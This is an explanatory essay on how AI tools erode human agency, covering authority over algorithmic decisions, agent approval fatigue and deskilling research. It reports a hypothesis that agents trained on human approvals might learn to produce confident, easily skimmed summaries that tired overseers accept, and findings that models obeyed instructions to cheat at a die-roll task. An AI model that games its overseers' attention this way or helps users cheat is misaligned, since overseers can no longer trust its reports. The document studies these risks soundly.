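Because trials with people take months and companies replace their models faster than that, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) built *HumanAgencyBench*, an automated test of how models behave. It has 500 questions for each of six kinds of behaviour that the researchers think support agency. A language model wrote the questions, playing the part of the user.

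| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | Leaves out information that the answer depends on | 24.2% |
| Avoiding value manipulation | States an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, that conflicts with a conventional benefit such as money | 42.1% |
| Correcting misinformation | Slips one false claim into a long paragraph | 39.6% |
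| Deferring important decisions | Asks the AI to make a major life decision and promises to act on the answer | 39.2% |
| Encouraging learning | Asks for guidance towards an answer without being told it | 33.5% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | Proposes that the AI become a partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

Each reply starts with 10 points, and another AI model, OpenAI's o3, deducts points for specific faults. On encouraging learning, for example, a reply loses 7 points if it gives the full answer and 4 if it contains no guiding questions. Sturgeon and colleagues also had 468 people assess some of the replies. The scores from o3 matched the people's average assessment only moderately, but more closely than individual people's assessments matched the average of the others.

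The woman's question about her marriage falls under deferring important decisions. In a typical reply to such questions, the model hesitated, then recommended a course of action anyway. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5% on deferring important decisions, OpenAI's 26.1% and those of Elon Musk's company xAI 17.8%. But Anthropic's models came last on avoiding value manipulation, with 25.1%. A model that readily pushes back may protect users from rash decisions but also try to talk them out of unusual values they really hold.

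Sturgeon and colleagues tested 25 models, the newest of which included GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude 4.1 Opus. Newer models have since replaced all three, and the old scores are a poor guide to how their successors would perform. Support for agency evidently does not come with greater capability, since scores have moved sharply in both directions from one generation to the next. Many older models almost never asked clarifying questions, while the newest four in the test scored between 62% and 81% on asking them. On maintaining social boundaries, Anthropic's models fell from around 90% in the Claude 3.5 generation to between 12% and 24% in the next.

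The scores also depend on contestable views about what agency requires, as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge, and each test covers only one reply. A woman who has thought about her marriage for two years and talked to her sister and a counsellor might reasonably want a frank opinion, but a model that gave one would lose points. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest randomised trials of how these behaviours affect people. Such a trial could give people facing a major decision one kind of chatbot or the other, then ask them a year later whether they still stood by their choice.

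## Who has the authority to act against the machine

A woman who dislikes a chatbot's advice about her marriage can close the app. Someone who uses AI at work may find its advice harder to ignore, even if the employer's rules give them the final decision. In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A manager may have the right to reject any proposal, but if she knows far less than the subordinate who wrote it, she will usually approve it. An AI system can take the subordinate's place and leave the person with only formal authority.

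### How a final decision becomes a formality

Often the person has too little time. Patients suing the American insurer Cigna allege that its PxDx system let doctors refuse claims in batches, at about one a second, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, a post on HEALTH CARE un-covered, a blog critical of the industry. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that Cigna is fighting the case and that the patients want to represent a class of 3 million people. If the allegation is true, the doctors cannot have read the claims they refused.

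More time does not help someone who cannot see the evidence. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) describe a program that classifies a patient as fit to go home with physiotherapy. The patient cannot walk even on level ground and lives up several flights of stairs, but the program doesn't have this information. A clinician could correct the mistake if she knew which facts the program had used. If nobody can check those facts in a reasonable time, Janhonen and colleagues call the result "decision substitution", even if the vendor sells the program as decision support.

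Employers can also make it harder for staff to disagree with the AI. Some set targets for agreement, so every departure counts against an employee, even if it was right. Others ask for reasons only when staff depart from the AI's advice. If each explanation takes 15 minutes to write, an official who disagrees with the AI in eight of the day's 40 cases spends two extra hours on them.

Fear of blame works in a similar way. Suppose the official thinks there is a 60% chance that the AI is wrong about a case, and expects three times as much blame for a mistake she makes by overriding it as for one she makes by following it. Her expected blame is 0.4 × 3, or 1.2, if she overrides the AI and 0.6 × 1, or 0.6, if she follows it. To protect herself, she should follow the AI even though she thinks it is probably wrong, and override it only if she is more than 75% sure that it is wrong.

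Several of these pressures seem to have combined in Polish job centres, where from 2014 a program sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the category but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group, attributed this to lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective.

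### The nH Predict algorithm

The most fully reported case concerns older Americans who need rehabilitation in a nursing home after leaving hospital. Many have Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide publicly funded cover and decide how long to pay for a stay. UnitedHealth Group, the largest of these insurers, bought naviHealth in 2020. The naviHealth algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with records of six million earlier patients to estimate how many days the patient will stay.

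Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated the algorithm in 2023 for the health news outlet STAT, in articles collected on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. They relied on internal documents and former employees, most of whom were anonymous. According to the documents, naviHealth told case managers in 2022 to keep patients' total days within 3% of the total the algorithm predicted, and lowered the limit to 1% in 2023. Under the 1% limit, if the algorithm predicted a combined 100 days for ten patients, they could stay a combined 101 days.

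A single extension could exceed that allowance. A nursing home association told the Senate about a patient whose predicted stay was 13.2 days but who had a prescription for 16 more days of intravenous medicine. Sixteen days is 1% of 1,600 days, so unless other patients left early, it would take about 94 patients with predicted stays of 17 days to absorb that extension. A case manager who spoke to STAT had 27 patients at the time and had recently had 40.

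Former case managers said supervisors questioned them when patients stayed longer than predicted, and that physician reviewers refused most of their requests for extensions. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her for missing paperwork deadlines and performance goals, including the length-of-stay target. When staff complained that one physician kept overruling them, a supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A training document suggested asking "Why would this patient be any different?" when a nursing home thought it was unsafe for a patient to leave.

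In *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth told a court that only physicians refuse care, that they assess each patient individually, and that they do not rely on the nH Predict algorithm. It employs about 122 of these physicians and 2,000 care coordinators, who may approve care but not refuse it. The company had earlier told STAT that the 1% target used company-wide data, was one of several performance measures, and did not apply to any individual patient's care.

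The two accounts agree that nH Predict influences when somebody asks whether payment should stop, which is a mild form of agenda control. UnitedHealth Group says coordinators use the algorithm to help set the date on which they review whether a patient still qualifies, though they choose the final date.

#### What officials have found

Judges have ruled for individual patients. Dolores Millam broke her leg in 2020, and her doctor told her to keep her weight off it for at least six weeks. The algorithm predicted a 15-day stay, and UnitedHealthcare stopped paying a few days after that. Her stay lasted nearly three months and cost almost $40,000, and a judge later ruled that the insurer should pay in full. The ruling did not establish that the algorithm had caused the insurer to stop paying.

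In June 2026 the US health department's inspector general published wider figures in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*. In June 2024, nineteen insurers refused 12% of requests to admit patients to skilled nursing facilities. Patients or their providers appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. Where naviHealth had made the original decision, they reversed 97%.

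Out of 1,000 requests, insurers refused about 120, received about 22 appeals and reversed about 21 of the refusals, or 17%. If the refusals that nobody appealed were as weak as the appealed ones, about 95% of all refusals were wrong, but the share could be much closer to 17% if people appealed only the strongest cases. These figures concern admission, not length of stay, and UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using nH Predict for admission decisions in May 2023. The inspector general's report is strong evidence of bad refusals but not direct evidence about the algorithm.

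#### The lawsuit

The family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle, sued UnitedHealth with other patients in November 2023. They allege the company knew that its model had a "90% error rate" and that only about 0.2% of patients would appeal, according to AGG's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*. As HEALTH CARE un-covered points out, the 90% is the share of challenged refusals that were later reversed, so it has the same weakness as the inspector general's 95%.

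In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The surviving claims concern whether UnitedHealth broke its promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026 a magistrate judge's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) required the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, but not the source code. The order cites a 2024 Senate report, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The company adopted both together, so we can't tell from the rise how much the algorithm contributed.

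No court has yet ruled on whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the patients have until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a wider class, and the case should be ready for trial around December 2027.

A verdict might not settle who had real authority. Physicians could have personally made every refusal, as UnitedHealth says, while the case managers who knew the patients could no longer risk asking for more days.

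### Judges and child-welfare screeners

Other officials have kept much more control when using similar tools. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score before setting bail, and made release without a cash payment the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Judges could depart from the default by giving a reason. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that releases rose only slightly and that the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Having to give a reason evidently does not take away a person's authority if the reason can be brief and nobody punishes them for departing from the default.

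The judges did not always use that authority well. The economist Alex Albright found that they departed from the lenient default more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same moderate score. In another American court system, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges did no better than chance. The other 10% outperformed it, apparently because they made better use of information that the algorithm lacked.

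The best evidence that staff can catch a machine's errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect, a screener decides whether to send an investigator. Since 2016, the screener has also seen a score from 1 to 20, which uses county records to estimate how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years. For the highest scores, an investigation is the default, and the screener needs a supervisor's permission to skip it.

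For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova compared these with the correct scores and found that screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's permission. Nobody had told the screeners about the fault, but they had heard the caller and could look up the family's records.

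Later research found that the screeners disagreed with the tool about a third of the time. If the county had followed the scores alone, the gap between the shares of Black and white children it investigated would have been about 20 percentage points. The screeners' decisions reduced it to 9. But in interviews with Kawakami and colleagues, screeners described organisational pressures that affected how far they relied on the tool.

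The screeners had their own evidence about each family, as naviHealth's case managers had about their patients. If STAT's account is right, the main difference is that naviHealth measured its staff against the algorithm's numbers.

### What an override rate can and cannot show

An override rate depends on how good the tool is as well as on how free the person is, so the Polish clerks' rate of under 1% does not prove that they had lost control, nor does the screeners' rate of about a third prove that they had kept it. Suppose a tool is wrong in 2 cases out of 100. An official who spots both errors and overrides them gets all 100 cases right. A colleague who overrides two cases at random will usually pick two that were correct and get 96 right. Both have an override rate of 2%, so the rate cannot be used to tell which of them exercised judgement.

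A high override rate is no better as proof than a low one, since most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied would have made better decisions by overriding less. The measure that matters is whether people override more often when the machine is wrong, which was called discrimination in the discussion of doctors. The fault in Allegheny made this measurable by accident. In Poland, the rate alone doesn't show how many of the program's categories the clerks should have changed, so Panoptykon's findings about why they did not change them are stronger evidence.

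Agreement between a doctor and an AI can mislead even when their judgments look independent. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius et al., 2026) cites an estimate that in 5% to 30% of clinical decisions, depending on how accurate the doctor and the AI are, the AI confirms a doctor's mistake and the doctor accepts the confirmation uncritically. Such a doctor may be free to override the AI but has no prompt to do so.

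### Agents that ask for permission

An AI agent carries out a series of steps by itself, such as editing files, sending messages or making payments. Many agents pause for their user's approval before certain steps. Someone using a risk score makes one decision per case, but an agent's user may face dozens of approval requests an hour, many about details of a plan she did not write.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that approving an agent's steps becomes routine and that "oversight degrades the overseer". The user is trying to get her own work done while checking whether each step is accurate, safe and consistent with earlier ones. The agent produces its reasoning, plans and results faster than she can read them, so she starts to take shortcuts, as experienced programmers also do. Some assume, for example, that an agent will do what its plan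 says, or that code is correct if it passes its tests. As her attention drifts, she loses track of what the agent is doing and becomes less able to step in when it matters.

A long run of harmless requests encourages the habit of approving, but it is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a user has approved 200 steps and none did any damage, the true rate of damaging steps could still be as high as about 1.5%, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of trials. At that rate, a user who approves 100 steps a day would approve more than one damaging step a day on average.

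Mitchell and colleagues add that routine approval could affect the agents too. If a company treats approvals as evidence of success and trains its agents on them, the agents may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people accept. They do not show that this has happened. The warning signs they suggest are review times that fall while approval rates stay constant, and disagreement that declines as tasks get harder. The second sign is more informative than a general decline in disagreement, which could just mean that the agents have improved.

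They also answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that agents act instead of returning results for the user to judge, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Another is that clearer explanations will solve the problem. They agree that clearer explanations would help, but point out that a tired user may not read them and that they can be wrong. A third is that better-trained AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on people's approval cannot correct for careless approval.

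The argument is persuasive about badly designed approval systems, though some of its evidence comes from studies of other kinds of automation and from users' own reports. The argument also doesn't imply that people need to approve more requests, since a user who sees five important ones a day may have more real authority than one who clicks through five hundred.

### Who answers for the result

When a person approves an action they cannot assess, it is hard to say who is responsible for any harm it causes. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap. People are normally responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and can control it. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory follows rules that its maker did not write and its operator cannot predict. In Matthias's view, neither the maker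 nor the operator can then fairly be blamed, and the machine can't be blamed either.

One objection to the idea of a responsibility gap is that somebody chose to use an unpredictable machine. A person who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground cannot predict whom it will bite, but is still responsible for the bite. This argument is stronger when a hospital or insurer adopts a system without testing it than when everyone took reasonable care. John Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps may be welcome, because they can spare people the guilt of tragic choices in which every option wrongs someone. However, this does little for a patient who wants an explanation or compensation.

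The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a different failure, in which the nearest human wrongly takes the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it. She called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Mussie (2026), in *Beyond the Algorithm*, sees a similar danger in under-resourced African clinics, where staff may have to answer for reasoning they did not write and could not fully control, while human oversight remains "formally intact".

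A person who serves as a crumple zone can still be at fault. In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The safety driver had been streaming a television show, and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber. Federal investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but also faulted Uber for failing to supervise its drivers or guard against the inattention that automation predictably causes. Prosecuting only the driver left out much of the explanation for the death.

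*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, sets out what it would take to avoid both failures. The phrase "meaningful human control" came from debates about autonomous weapons. Their account has two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The whole system, including the people and institutions in it, responds to the relevant moral reasons and to the facts of the situation.
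- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

On this account, a person who presses a button without understanding the system does not have meaningful control over it. A machine can be under meaningful control even while nobody is supervising it, as long as its behaviour follows the right reasons and somebody can properly answer for it.

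The main difficulty is deciding whose reasons count. A system that ended nursing-home payments on schedule might track an insurer's reasons perfectly but not the patient's. The conditions are also hard to measure, since organisations can name a responsible person without giving that person any power. Omeljančiuk and colleagues try to be more specific about medicine. They would give clinical judgement priority, forbid forced automation, make outputs traceable and explainable, tell patients about the AI, and keep authority with clinicians. Giving clinical judgement priority could harm patients where a system is more accurate than the doctor, though the researchers accept that refusing without good reason to use a tool proven to reduce errors would be a professional failure.

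### Delegating dishonesty

People can also use a machine to avoid feeling responsible for something they want, unlike in the earlier cases, where they wanted to resist the machine and couldn't. In 2025 Nils Köbis and colleagues published experiments in *Nature* with more than 8,000 people. In the main task, participants reported the results of die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could gain by lying.

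When people reported die rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. Among those who delegated the reporting to a machine, about 75% were honest if they had to write explicit rules for it, such as "if the roll is 3, report 3". If they only had to set a dial between "maximise accuracy" and "maximise profit", which let them profit from a lie without stating one, no more than 16% chose full honesty.

In further experiments, people gave written instructions to language models or to human agents. They did not consistently ask the models to cheat more than they asked the human agents to. But the models were far more likely to obey fully dishonest instructions, which the human agents often refused even though obeying would have paid them more. Telling the models specifically not to cheat at this task reduced their compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

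The stakes were small, and companies have since replaced the models, though the finding about the dial depends less on which model people used. Similarly, a manager who sets a target of "within 1% of the prediction" never has to tell anyone to send home a patient who still needs care. Delegating to people can also hide responsibility, but a human subordinate may refuse, and replacing subordinates with compliant machines removes that check.

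### Many sensible delegations

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the worry from single workplaces to whole societies. It starts from the claim that economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This need gives ordinary people influence, even when nobody intends it, because they can strike, resign or refuse an order.

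If AI can do most of this work better and more cheaply, each organisation has a good reason to hand it over. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* illustrates the pressure with a hammer factory. The owner wants to keep the staff, but a competitor brings in robots and cuts its prices, so the owner must do the same or close. Armies face similar pressure if their enemies make decisions faster with AI. The losses can then reinforce one another, even if no machine disobeys anyone or tries to seize power, because companies that no longer depend on workers can use their wealth to influence laws, and governments that no longer depend on taxpayers have less reason to stop them.

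Each delegation could pass Raz's test while the harm accumulates, as with Danaher's worry about passive lives. Here the harm is a loss of people's bargaining power, which no single decision-maker controls.

Critics argue that if AI systems faithfully serve the people who use them, those people could ask the systems to warn them about a loss of influence and help them prevent it. This assumes that people with conflicting interests can agree to act on the warning. Critics also argue that people who own shares or land can keep economic power without working, but this protects owners better than everyone else.

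The claim that rights depend on usefulness is also debatable. Kulveit told CBS News that countries run by AI might resemble oil states, which tend to be authoritarian because they do not rely on most of their citizens for taxes. Norway is an oil-rich democracy, and retired people in many countries have considerable political influence although they neither work nor fight. But neither example shows what would happen in a country where hardly anyone's work was needed, because Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day.

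The steps in the argument are plausible, but there is little direct evidence for the later ones, so it supports concern more than a forecast. Critics and supporters differ most over whether people would notice the loss in time to reverse it. Voters could, for instance, pass a law reserving certain decisions for humans. Kulveit and colleagues fear that by then voters might depend on AI systems for their income and for much of what they know about the choice.

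## What happens to a person's skills over time

To take a decision back from an AI system, people must be able to make it themselves. An official with plenty of time and a supportive supervisor still can't correct a program if she no longer knows how to do the task herself. Deskilling means losing an ability, or failing to acquire it, because a machine does the work instead. People can also lose confidence in an ability they still have, and then fail to use it when they should.

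### Practice and feedback

People keep a skill by using it and finding out how well they did. A pathologist working alone grades a biopsy, then learns from a colleague's opinion or the patient's later health whether she was right. If an AI label is already on the slide, she may never form her own view. Any feedback she gets is then about the label, so she learns how accurate the program is but not how well she grades biopsies.

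The effect of an AI program's labels on a pathologist's skill depends on how skilled she was when she began using them. An experienced pathologist may slowly lose her ability to grade without them. A trainee who has always had them may never acquire that ability, because she sees correct answers without making the mistakes that would teach her why they are correct. Another pathologist may still grade as well on her own as she ever did but have no recent evidence of it, since the program contributed to all her successes. She may then accept a wrong label that she would once have rejected.

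Buijsman and colleagues cite examples of all three. Auditors who had mainly worked with support software were worse at audit tasks than equally experienced colleagues. Students who reviewed classmates' work with an AI tool wrote shorter, more generic comments once they lost it, which suggests they had depended on the tool without learning from it. Doctors who had relied on decision-support systems were less confident in their own diagnoses. Some of this research is more than ten years old and concerns simpler software, so it shows that these effects can happen but not how common they are with current AI.

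### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of doctors losing a skill comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. In late 2021, the centres began using software that marks possible growths during colonoscopy, and from then on the date of an examination determined whether the software was on. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the centres introduced the software with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it.

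The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

| Examinations without AI | Before its introduction | After its introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examinations | 795 | 648 |
| Doctor found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Doctor found cancer | 0.8% | 1.2% |

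Once doctors had been using AI, the share of patients in whom they found an adenoma fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between patients, including age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69). Detection of advanced adenomas and cancers did not fall, but both are too rare for a study of this size to reveal a modest change.

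### Why the cause is uncertain

Measuring the effect of AI requires an estimate of how many adenomas these doctors would have found in early 2022 if they had never used the software. Budzyń and colleagues used the results from late 2021 as a substitute, which works only if nothing else changed. But Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382.

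The patients' median age also fell from 62 to 59, and doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over but only 14.8% of younger ones. But for age alone to lower the overall rate by 6 points, the share of older patients would have had to fall by about 29 points, far more than a three-year drop in the median suggests. The second period included more men, which should have raised the rate because men have more adenomas.

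The differences that the researchers recorded do not explain the drop, but others might. The researchers did not know why 37% of the patients were having a colonoscopy. They also had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera. Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that this could affect detection considerably. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck.

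In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the computer scientist Venet Osmani suggests that a heavier workload may have tired the doctors. This is hard to judge because the study did not count the screening examinations that had stopped, so the doctors' total workload may have grown less than the figures imply. Osmani also doubts that people with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. This objection is stronger, especially since the doctors still did 47% of their examinations without AI in the second period. If the software did cause the drop, it more likely changed their habits than destroyed an ability. For example, they may have got used to waiting for a mark on the screen.

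The study is harder to interpret because, on days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before they had the software. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been looking less carefully whether or not they were using AI.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI, because doctors in the comparison groups might have become worse at working without it. A large study of American veterans' hospitals gives some reason to doubt this. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 facilities that received AI devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 that did not. AI appeared to help even when the comparison group was doctors who had no device at work to make them complacent.

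### Letters and later studies

In a letter responding to the Polish study, published in the same journal under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors may have reallocated their skills. If software reliably points out growths, a doctor can spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The Polish study did not measure those other tasks, so it can't show whether the doctors improved at them.

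In the same correspondence, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov are more worried. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the image when AI was on, and fear that trainees will learn to look for the software's marks instead of polyps. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter. They agreed that the effect might be larger for serrated lesions, growths that take more effort to spot and that they had left out of their detection rate.

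A Norwegian trial has since tested what happens when doctors stop using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

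| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's performance after AI differed significantly from its performance before. The inexperienced doctors appeared to gain 4.4 points, but almost all of that gain disappeared when the analysis adjusted for which doctors did the examinations, because the three with the lowest initial rates did very few in the last phase. The group also had over a year more experience by then, which could have hidden some loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the trial does not rule out an effect nearly as large as the Polish one.

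Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A temporary effect would fit a changed habit, which people can drop much faster than they can relearn a lost skill.

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one centre for three years. Half the examination rooms had AI, and the researchers compared 2,356 patients examined with it to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before AI arrived kept improving in the rooms without it, and the weaker ones stayed about the same. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that the study team included developers of the AI system.

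Henry and East noted in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) that doctors had found 31 invasive cancers in the group without AI and 16 in the group with it. They suspect that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. Okumura's team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that these cancers averaged 2 cm across, so unmeasured differences between the patients were a more likely explanation. That is plausible, but unmeasured differences could also hide a decline in skill, which weakens the team's own main finding.

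AI may help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025) compares doctors who trained with AI to doctors who trained without it, once both groups were working independently. Those who trained with AI found adenomas in a larger share of their patients, by about 5 percentage points, and spent 0.8 minutes longer withdrawing the camera. The study covered 6,000 patients but only six doctors, so a few unusually careful people could account for the result.

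Together, these studies suggest that experienced colonoscopists are unlikely to lose skill permanently over the periods covered. They provide much less evidence about a doctor who uses AI at every examination for ten years, or about harder skills such as diagnosis.

### Fractions without the chatbot

Experiments outside medicine can assign people to use AI or not, which removes the main weakness of the Polish study. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked American adults to solve fraction problems. One group had a GPT-5 chatbot that already had the answers, so they could get a solution by typing "answer?". After 11 or 12 problems, the researchers removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone.

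| Final three problems | With AI earlier | Without AI earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (305 people): solved | 57% | 74% |
| Experiment 1: skipped | 20% | 11% |
| Experiment 2 (585 people): solved | 71% | 77% |
| Experiment 2: skipped | 10% | 7% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass that test by copying the chatbot's answers. The second experiment excluded people based on a test they took before anyone had AI, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in how often people skipped problems could have been due to chance in that experiment. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found a similar pattern.

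How people used the chatbot seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI, and those who had the chatbot but did not use it solved 89%. All these groups had scored similarly on the first test. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for hints may simply have been more motivated.

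A session of about 15 minutes cannot have erased anyone's knowledge of fractions. The people without AI had just practised on a dozen problems and seen the correct solution after each mistake, while many of those with AI had practised very little. The skipped problems suggest that some had become less willing to try, though nobody lost money by skipping. The experiment therefore shows how deskilling might begin, but not that it lasts. Liu and colleagues cite a longer study by Bastani and colleagues, in which secondary-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version that acted more like a tutor did less harm.

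### Cognitive surrender

People who often copy a machine's answers without thinking will get little practice. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call such copying "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts the machine's judgement as her own. They distinguish it from offloading, in which she hands over a limited task, such as a multiplication, but stays in charge of the reasoning.

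Shaw and Nave, at the Wharton School, ran three experiments with 1,372 people. They adapted a test whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think of 10 cents. Participants could consult a chatbot, and did so on more than half of the questions. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to be right on some questions and wrong on others.

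In the first experiment, people were 25 percentage points more accurate than without AI when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* reports that people accepted wrong answers 80% of the time. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after errors. Later experiments added time pressure, or payment and feedback for each question, but the pattern remained. People who trusted AI more, enjoyed thinking less or scored lower on reasoning ability were more likely to accept its wrong answers.

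By these figures, a chatbot that was right more than 37.5% of the time would have raised average accuracy, because 25 × 0.375 equals 15 × 0.625. Surrender can therefore help people answer correctly, even though it is a bad way to learn. The experiments did not test people after taking the chatbot away, so they do not show whether people lost skill. Shaw and Nave also propose that AI now forms a third system of thought, alongside intuition and deliberation, but automation bias could explain the same results.

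The rise in confidence complicates the third kind of harm. Doctors who relied on older systems came to doubt themselves, while people in these experiments became too sure. Both groups no longer judge accurately what they can do alone, and they are likely to make opposite mistakes about when to ask for help.

### When a lost skill reduces agency

People have always given up skills such as navigating by the stars. Sharma and colleagues' definition of disempowerment suggests that losing a skill reduces a person's agency only if she needs it to see her situation accurately, judge what matters or act on that judgement.

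By this criterion, a sailor with GPS has lost nothing, because she knows her position more precisely than a navigator with a sextant did and can still choose her own port and steer to it. But a doctor who can no longer tell when the AI is wrong has lost something important, because even if the AI is right about most patients, she has no way to know whether to believe it about the one she is treating.

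A sailor who uses satellite navigation could not calculate her position from the signals herself, but she can check the screen against the coastline, the chart and the depth of the water without knowing any astronomy. She needs to be able to check the machine, which may be much easier than doing its work. Similarly, a nurse who has forgotten long division can still notice a dose that is ten times too large if she can estimate.

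In medicine, checking is often as hard as doing. During a colonoscopy, a doctor only has to recognise an adenoma to judge a spot that the software has marked, but she has to search the whole bowel wall to find an adenoma that it has missed. That searching skill seemed to decline in Poland. The criterion supports Buijsman and colleagues' view that losing the ability to code unaided is a fairly minor loss for a programmer, but only if she can still tell whether the finished program does what she wanted.

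A skill can also help people judge what matters. Suppose a woman has a chatbot write every difficult message to her husband. The messages may be better than her own, but writing her own helped her work out what she wanted to say. If she can no longer work that out without help, she has lost some of her ability to judge what matters to her, as well as a writing skill.

Confidence mainly affects the last part of the criterion, acting. A doctor may see that the AI is wrong and know what her patient wants, yet not trust herself enough to overrule the AI. She still has her skills but can't fully use them. But losing confidence is not always harmful. If a doctor used to overrate herself and has learned that the AI is usually right, she now sees her situation more accurately.

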